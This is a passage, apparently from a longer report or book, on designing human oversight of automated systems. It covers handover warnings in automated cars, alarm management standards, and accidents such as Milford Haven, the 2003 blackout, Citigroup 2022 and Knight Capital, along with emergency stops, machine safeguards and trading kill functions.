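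The regulation, which will be number 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries that are party to the agreement have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel set of rules covers a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, but according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these are a non-binding template that each country can decide whether to use.

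The new rules also require the car to check that the driver is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody is available or the driver fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the safe state at the end of the process. Unlike a simple timer, a readiness check could detect that a driver has grabbed the wheel without looking up.

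The main argument against a fixed number of seconds is that no single period suits every handover. Liang and colleagues reviewed studies whose recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In one study, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a budget that the car adjusts to the driver and the situation. A legal minimum could also become the period that every manufacturer uses, including those whose drivers need longer.

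But an adjustable budget depends on predicting how long this driver will take. Liang and colleagues consider the driver's physical readiness and gaze well-tested predictors, and measures such as heart rate promising but less reliable. A driver who needs longer than predicted bears the consequences.

A fixed minimum warning period is also easy for a regulator to test, and drivers can rely on it when they change cars. Manufacturers have a reason to prefer a short period, because a car that must give more warning has to detect its limits from further away. In Britain, a manufacturer that chose the period would also be choosing when the driver can start to be blamed.

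To show in its safety case, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of drivers respond too late, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 drivers and find none who did. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 proposal removed references to user numbers and sample-size methods from the guidance on sufficient testing of the fallback response. A separate proposal encouraged manufacturers to justify their number of participants with calculations and to test people other than engineers.

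Regulators should require both a minimum handover time and a safety case. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum for planned handovers, but the manufacturer should have to show from the full distribution of takeover times whether its drivers need longer. Even with this minimum, the driver alone would not be a dependable safeguard. In the worked example, 10 seconds still left one driver in twelve with less than the 4 seconds needed to steer or brake, so the car has to be able to keep that driver safe too.

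## Telling the overseer what the system is doing

A ten-second warning is of little use to a driver who spends eight seconds working out what the car is doing. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor information about what a system is doing causes most of the trouble that people blame on too much automation.

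His main cases come from aviation. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control. On another flight, an autopilot masked a fuel leak by turning the control wheel further and further to keep the wings level. The flight engineer happened to notice that the wrong tank was emptying and mentioned it to the captain, who then saw that the wheel was turned to one side.

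Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew. Norman also cites the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft at Cape Cod to show that silence does harm even without automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered him anyway.

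In both autopilot cases the information was in the cockpit, since the autopilot moves the same wheel that the pilots use. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer still didn't notice the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. A designer therefore hasn't met the duty to inform an overseer just because the evidence was somewhere in front of her.

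Norman thought designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. He wanted machines to comment on their work as a colleague does, but conceded that nobody knew how to make them do this in general. He also conceded that existing attempts either gave too little information or nagged. Language models can now write such a commentary, but it helps only if it is accurate and the overseer reads it.

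Better feedback would not have restored a pilot's lost flying skills or stopped Vasquez from using a phone at Tempe. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman himself stressed complacency, writing that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there". But designers can correct poor feedback, the fault he originally identified, before anyone starts work.

### Losing track of the mode

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given command. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of modes in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). With simple equipment, a mode error usually meant taking an action that was wrong for the current mode, such as typing a number meant for another one. Newer autopilots had more modes and could switch between them without a command from the crew, so a pilot could also make an error by failing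 to respond to a change she hadn't noticed.

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was probably set to a mode in which the digits they entered meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate. Airbus later changed it to show rates of descent with four digits. The throttle label in the 2009 Amsterdam crash was similarly ambiguous.

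### What to show

As Leveson argued, any controller needs a goal and an up-to-date picture of the process. For someone overseeing automation, the process includes the automation itself. The overseer therefore needs six kinds of information, each of which was missing or hard to see in at least one accident.

| What the overseer needs to know | Why she needs it | Where it was missing or obscure |
|---|---|---|
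| Current mode | The same command can have different effects | Strasbourg, Amsterdam |
| What the system will do next | She can object before it acts | Tempe: no sign that the software was withholding the brakes |
| Distance from its limits | She can prepare before it runs out of room | The China Airlines autopilot |
| Confidence | She knows where to look harder | Tempe: the software kept reclassifying Herzberg for four seconds |
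| What has failed, including the display | She knows which readings to distrust | Ohio in 2003, Citigroup in 2022 |
| What she must do, and by when | She can judge whether there is time to investigate | Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |

Distance from limits is probably the easiest of these to add. An autopilot has to calculate how much correction it is applying, so it could show that it is using 70 percent of the correction available and that the figure is rising. A grid display can do the same for a line's load, and a payment system can do the same for the share of a daily limit that a customer has spent.

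Showing all six on the screen at all times would make important changes hard to notice. Designers usually display the mode and the limits constantly and use alarms for whatever needs a response. Process plants have the most developed rules for deciding what should trigger an alarm.

### What counts as an alarm

Three documents set these rules. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Both standards are aligned with the guide, according to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*.

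Under ISA-18.2, an alarm is an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Training slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, IChemE (2021), say that normal events such as "pump stopped" or "valve closed" should therefore not be alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that operators must have time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. A designer can apply these rules by writing down what the operator should do about each proposed alarm and moving any event that requires no action to a log.

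Each alarm then gets a priority, based on how serious the consequences would be and how little time there is to prevent them. EEMUA recommends making about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as the start of an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is for floods to take up less than 1 percent of the time.

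Actual plants have been far from these figures, as a comparison in the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows.

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Alarms still active at a typical moment | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Low / medium / high priority (%) | 80/15/5 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 |

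The target of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes. The operator in the pressure example took nine minutes to notice, diagnose and correct the fault, so she could just keep up with that rate. At 350 alarms in ten minutes, she would have less than two seconds for each. Investigators at an Esso plant counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

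In a thesis comparing company alarm records with the three documents, Hills found that plants also gave alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standards advise. This is understandable, since engineers may have to answer for rating an alarm too low after an accident, but nobody investigates them for rating one too high. As a result, a third of the operator's alarms are marked as most urgent, which makes it harder for her to tell which to handle first.

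### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down most of the neighbouring cracking plant but kept one unit, the catalytic cracker, running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes what followed.

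A valve at the outlet of one vessel had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. The flare system was not designed for so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the storm first upset the plant. The explosion had disabled the flare, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

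HSE's later guidance sheet, *Better alarm handling* (2000), reports that 275 alarms reached the two operators in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage.

Fewer alarms would have helped, but to discover the closed valve, the operators needed to see that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. No single instrument measured that, and HSE found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. After its full investigation, it recommended overview displays that, where appropriate, summarise how much material enters and leaves. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. That attempt was partly a human decision, but the operators made it while their screen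 wrongly showed the valve as open.

### Ohio, 2003

The operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms, whereas those in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, lost theirs completely. The program that produced their visual and audible alarms stopped working at about 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The screens gave no sign of this, so the operators could not tell from them whether the alarm system had failed or the grid had no problems to report.

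The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official account, describes how the alarm system failed at the power company FirstEnergy. At 14:27 a high-voltage line tripped and reconnected itself. A neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm. By 14:54 both the main server running the alarm program and its backup had failed. The computer staff restarted them by 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not check with the operators.

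Meanwhile, at 15:05, a line sagged into a tree and disconnected. Two more lines failed in the same way by 15:42, each adding load to the remaining lines. The operators did not know that the three lines were out, so they "took no action", as the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* put it. Shortly after 16:05 another important line tripped and the failures spread beyond anyone's control. About 50 million people lost power.

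*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, called the operators "complicit in this deficiency" because they took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm program, although no new alarms had arrived in that time. The operators did have clues, including the telephone call. But an absence is among the hardest things to detect, and the computer staff who knew that the servers had failed did not tell them.

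A machine can watch for silence much better than a person can. If alarms arrive independently at an average of one every ten minutes, the chance of none in an hour is *e*⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400, so software could flag such a gap. This works less well in plants that manage their alarms better, because long silences are normal there. A more dependable method is to send a test signal through the whole alarm system every minute or so and have a separate device sound if the signal does not arrive. FirstEnergy's operators also lacked a wall map showing which lines were in service. Many control rooms had one, and it might have revealed the outages.

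The alarm failure did not cause the blackout by itself. BTW Media points out that the first of the three lines failed more than 50 minutes after the alarms did, and that the grid was within its operating limits until then. Untrimmed trees also contributed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* first lists FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system, including its lack of an effective way to analyse what the loss of another line would do. With such an analysis, or with working alarms, the operators would at least have known that they had to decide whether to cut off customers.

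### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. As at Strasbourg, the same digits had two meanings, and the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Two British regulators' reports, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), reconstruct the next quarter of an hour.

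The trader checked the order. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, which was about $7,684. That morning the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price instead of showing an error. The field therefore read −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

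At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. Sixty-five came from hard limits, which block an order, and the rest from soft limits, which a trader can dismiss. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the total could not be found. Reading every warning would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", which the software allowed without scrolling.

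The hard limits removed $248 billion of the order. A final box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

That last click suggests that a clearer message may not solve the problem. The confirmation box showed the correct figure, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, in a short table. But the box was routine, and it appeared straight after another that traders were used to dismissing. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that the warning pop-up appeared frequently. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that August that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode soft limits appropriately.

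Two teams were supposed to catch such errors once trading began. One was away on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, that desk searched newswires for an explanation. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Filtering is a standard way to reduce alarm floods, but here it removed nearly all the evidence of one large mistake. A filter that grouped the alerts by trader and showed one line with the combined value would have reduced their number without hiding the problem.

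The trader found the error at 09:07 on a separate system that showed the desk's overall exposure. This was the only screen with a figure that clashed with a definite expectation. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075 billion and saw minus $800 million, growing fast. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and by then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. Much of their criticism concerned missing or badly set hard limits.

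### When most alarms are false

All three companies could have had better displays, but even a well-designed alarm has a limit set by arithmetic. Suppose an automated system makes a million decisions and one in 10,000 is faulty. A detector catches 99 percent of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

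where *p* is the share of decisions that are faulty, *h* is the share of faults the detector catches, and *f* is the share of sound decisions it flags. There are 100 faulty decisions, and it catches 99. There are also 999,900 sound decisions, and it flags 9,999 of those. Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or just under 1 percent.

An overseer who learns from experience will correctly conclude that almost every alarm is false. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An overseer who did the same here would investigate one alarm in a hundred and find about one of the 99 faults. The detector's 99 percent would then be almost useless to her, but after an accident its maker could still cite the figure as proof that she had been warned.

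The designer can raise the threshold so that the detector needs stronger evidence to sound. The table below uses the same bell-curve model as the earlier fraud example and an assumed five minutes to check each alarm.

| Sound decisions flagged | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 842 hours |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% | 91 hours |
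| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% | 15 hours |

Moving from the first row to the second means missing five more faults but avoiding about 9,000 false alarms. This is worth doing unless missing one fault is worse than about 1,800 false alarms, or 150 hours of checking. The higher threshold is clearly better if the fault is a wrongly released payment of a few hundred dollars. The lower one may be better if the fault could kill someone, but the employer then has to pay for the 842 hours of checking. The comparison assumes that the overseer checks the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which makes the low threshold look better than it is.

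A second detector that examines only the flagged decisions can do better than either change of threshold. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, 98 real faults and 100 false alarms remain, so about half the alarms are real. In practice the mistakes usually overlap, because both detectors tend to flag sound but unusual decisions.

Norman's paper criticised alarms that sound at a single threshold, and cited work by Robert Sorkin and colleagues on alarms that also indicate how likely a real problem is. With such an alarm, a fraud analyst could check the most suspicious payments first. The estimate gives people information that an on-off alarm leaves out, but it helps only if they use it sensibly.

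### Showing confidence and reasons

People who oversee AI systems often ask for this kind of information. In the 2025 grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues found that participants wanted to know what the AI was good at, how it reached its decisions, and exactly what their own role was. Participants preferred looking for the AI's typical errors and checking borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the displays that participants designed would help them catch more errors.

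In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Showing participants an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change this.

Explanations can also mislead. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

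Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence reduced the overestimation and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is the most encouraging of the recent results, but the participants were rating answers to exam-style questions, not overseeing a live system they might need to stop.

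A 2013 driving simulator study comes closer to an overseer's job. Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some of the 59 drivers the car's estimate of how well it could cope in snow. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. That is a good trade-off if the estimate is reliable. If the car overestimates its ability, as Uber's software did at Tempe, the display would encourage drivers to look away when they most need to watch the road.

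A confidence figure can be accurate on average without helping the overseer find faulty decisions. If one decision in 10,000 is faulty, a system that shows "99.99 percent confident" beside every decision is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can't tell which one to examine. The figure must be lower for faulty decisions, and designers should check that it is before displaying it. They should then test overseers with and without the display on the same planted faults, and count the faults each group stops and the sound decisions it overrides.

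## Stopping the system safely

An overseer who notices a fault may not have time to diagnose it. Some systems have a safe state that they can reach quickly and stay in, so it is usually right to stop them first and investigate afterwards. For example, a robot arm that isn't moving can't hit anyone, and a trading program that sends no orders can't buy anything by mistake.

Nearly all such systems have an off switch, but it is only useful in an emergency if it meets six requirements.

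| Requirement | Factory robot | Trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | A button wherever someone could be in danger | A control the risk officer can use without finding the trader |
| Works whatever the software is doing | A separate safety circuit stops the motors | A gateway that every order must pass through blocks them |
| Acts before harm | The arm halts before a walking person gets to it | A limit trips while the loss is still small |
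| Leads to a safe state | The gripper keeps hold of the casting | Someone can manage the positions that remain |
| Cannot restart by itself | Releasing the button only permits a restart | A named person has to switch the program back on |
| Known to those who need it | Everyone who enters the cell knows which machines the button stops | Staff know who may stop trading, and when |

### Emergency stops

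ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops, the red buttons on factory machines. The EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) makes similar requirements law. The button must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must work in every operating mode. After someone presses it, the stop command must last until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The button must also stop any other equipment that would be dangerous if left running.

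Cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous than a controlled stop, in which the motors brake the machine and lose power only once it is still. ISO 13850 allows both. A robot carrying a heavy casting, for example, may stop sooner if its motors help, and a gripper that opens when it loses power would drop the casting, possibly on someone. The Regulation therefore requires the fastest stop that creates no additional risks, and permits the button to trigger protective movements, such as rollers moving apart to free a trapped hand.

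An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and has a hand free to press it. Under the Regulation, it is "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The technician in the robot cell described earlier had no emergency stop within reach. She should have one, but an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel half a metre in the quarter of a second she needs just to react.

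People also need to know what each button stops. On a line of six robots, a button may stop one robot or all of them, and ISO 13850 requires designers to make this clear. A portable control panel can especially mislead people, because its red button may do nothing once someone has unplugged the panel.

### Keeping people away from moving parts

An interlocked guard is a gate or cover with a switch that stops the machine when it opens and prevents a start until it closes. This works only if the machine stops before the person gets to it. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger:

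S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the safeguard and the machine take to stop the movement, and C allows for how far someone can reach before the safeguard detects them. The usual walking speed is 1,600 mm per second. If the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 800 mm before the designer has added C. For a scanner that watches the floor at ground level, the standard's 2010 edition sets C at 1,200 mm, so the danger must be at least 2 metres from the edge of the scanned area. (The 2024 edition splits C into separate terms.)

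The stopping time T can grow as a machine ages. If worn brakes raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, a person can walk 320 mm further before the machine stops, so the scanner is now too close to the machine. The employer therefore has to remeasure the stopping time periodically. The formula also assumes that people walk, so someone who runs or falls towards the machine may reach it sooner than the formula predicts.

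Suppose the gate of the robot cell is 500 mm from the nearest point the arm can reach. The technician could get to that point before the arm stops. In that case, the Regulation also requires a guard lock, which holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. The designers then need to add a release on the inside, in case the gate locks behind her.

A technician who must be near a robot while it moves, for example to teach it a new path, holds a **three-position enabling device**, a switch that allows movement only while she presses it halfway. The robot stops if she lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also limits the robot to 250 mm per second in this mode. When a machine has to run with a guard open, the Regulation requires that triggering one of the machine's sensors cannot set it off. In the robot cell, that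 would have prevented the next casting from starting the arm while the technician was inside.

None of these devices replaces lockout for a longer job, because anyone can release an emergency stop. With lockout, each person who enters adds a personal lock, so the power stays off until the last one has left. They also have to release stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised load, and then try to start the machine to confirm that it won't start. Many of these entries are to clear jams, and the Regulation requires the maker of a machine that is likely to jam despite precautions to supply what people need to clear it safely.

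The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors replace the fence and the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. The calculation has to include the robot's own movement, because it may be travelling towards her:

separation = person's movement until the robot stops + robot's movement before it brakes + its braking distance + allowances

Suppose the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the allowances add up to 1.2 metres.

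| Robot speed | Time to stop | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 1.00 m | 3.64 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 2.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 1.78 m |

A robot that slows down early can keep working with someone much closer. But it produces less whenever somebody walks past, which gives a manager under pressure a reason to shrink the safety zones around it. The people who set production targets shouldn't be able to change these zones alone.

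### Autonomous machines and the 2027 rules

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The certification company Intertek notes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that a 2026 package of changes to EU digital law did not change that date. The package did change how EU law deals with AI in machines, in order to avoid overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Intertek expects the safety requirements for such AI to be added to the Machinery Regulation.

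The Regulation introduces a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry body CEMA, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor must be able to stop and restart it. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

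A remote stop depends on a communication link, which can fail. Under the Regulation, losing the connection must not create a hazard, prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, or make it start unexpectedly when the connection returns. A careful designer would make the machine stop by itself if it lost contact for more than a moment. That meets the second requirement in the first table, because the stop no longer depends on a message getting through.

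### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if it ran, even when the parent order was complete.

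In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

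The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, referring to SMARS and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. They also didn't meet the definition of an alarm used in process plants, because nobody had decided what the recipient should do.

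When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

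Senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in an account used for trades the system couldn't match. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alert and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

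Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code then started running on those servers as well.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

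A person watching a screen could not have been the main safeguard, because the positions grew too quickly. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion and, by a rough calculation, grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. An automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

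One of Knight's trading groups already ran strategies that shut down automatically when losses exceeded a limit. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a check to a list, but didn't consider how to stop wrong orders from any other system.

### Hard limits, soft limits and kill functions

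Hard limits, which block an order, and soft limits, which only warn, both act before the order leaves the firm. A **kill function** cancels orders that have reached the exchange but have not yet traded.

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule's European counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Britain has kept a version of RTS 6.

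| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before trading | Credit and capital limits for each customer and the whole firm; blocks on wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages; a cap on repeated executions |
| Alerts | Staff must get immediate reports of trades, with no set deadline for alerts | Within five seconds of the event |
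| Kill function | Not named | The firm must be able to cancel any or all open orders immediately |
| Review | At least yearly, with a certificate from the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment, approved by senior management |

The European provision that best fits the Knight case caps repeated executions. After a set number, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee switches it back on. Even in the short time allowed for an alert, five seconds, Knight's positions would have grown by about $12 million, and by another $150 million if someone had then taken a minute to decide. Alerts and kill functions can limit a loss that builds slowly, but only an automatic block is fast enough to stop a loop.

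RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without such records, a firm using its kill function could only cancel every order or guess which ones to cancel. Trading venues must have their own kill function, under rules reproduced in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. This gives a firm a second way to cancel its orders if its own software stops responding, provided its staff know whom to call at the venue.

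### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

A sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022 prompted European regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had them, but practices differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, then set out what it expects in the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

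The briefing isn't binding, but it states that firms must have hard limits that no trader or trading desk can override. Traders also mustn't be able to get round these limits by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch loops. For soft limits, it recommends that traders have to take an active step to proceed, such as re-entering the order details. That might have helped at Citigroup in 2022, where a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Repeated soft warnings should also alert the monitoring staff, according to the copy of the briefing published by the Dutch regulator AFM.

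In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined, but some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The review relied on firms' self-assessments, data and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would prevent another failure like Knight Capital's. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances from two of the firms.

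FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set limits on orders at unreasonable levels, exempted some types of order, or relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding them. Some had no adequate procedure for returning a limit to normal after raising it temporarily. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order that a soft limit had stopped, and that a supervisor review those reasons.

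Such faults can last for years. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports failings from November 2021 to April 2026 at TD Securities and Cowen, a broker that merged into it. One control compared each order with the share's average daily trading volume, and the firm had set the limit at 500 percent. An order for five days' average volume would have passed, although other limits might have caught it. The firm later cut the limit to 30 percent. Until July 2025, it also had no proper system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft limits.

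In 2023 Cowen told four regulators that it had fixed these faults or was fixing them, but it had not done so, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The fine was $85,000, which is unlikely to worry a large bank. Fear of a failure like Knight's is probably a stronger incentive, but it fades as years pass without an accident.

### The cost of stopping

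A kill function cancels open orders, but the firm still holds the positions from trades it has already made. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone uses the kill function between the two steps, the shares are left unprotected. When prices typically move 1 percent in a day, they move about 0.4 percent in an hour, so the firm could easily gain or lose $200,000 if it takes an hour to sell the futures.

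RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the kill function, another way to manage open orders and positions, and a way to shut a program down without disrupting the market. A firm can also prepare a partial stop that blocks new positions but still allows trades that reduce existing ones. Similarly, a robot in a controlled stop keeps its power until it has stopped moving.

Let *F* be the cost of stopping a healthy system and *L* the extra loss from letting a faulty one run while staff investigate. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is greater than

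*F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a false stop costs $200,000 and a fault like Knight's costs $10 million a minute, staff should stop the router rather than investigate for another minute if they think there is more than a 2 percent chance of a fault. If the fault would cost only $50,000 a minute, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and it makes sense to investigate first. Few people could work this out while an account fills with unexplained trades, so the firm should calculate the threshold in advance and turn it into a simple rule. The rule might require anyone on the risk desk to stop the router if an account exceeds ten times its limit and nobody can explain why within 30 seconds.

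The person who can stop the system also has to consider the consequences for herself. If she stops a healthy system, everyone sees the lost business and knows who caused it, but nobody sees the loss she prevents by stopping a faulty one early. At Knight, disconnecting the router would also have meant failing customers whose orders were being handled correctly. It isn't clear from the SEC's order whether anyone there considered disconnecting it and held back, but without guidance, anyone considering it would have been deciding alone.

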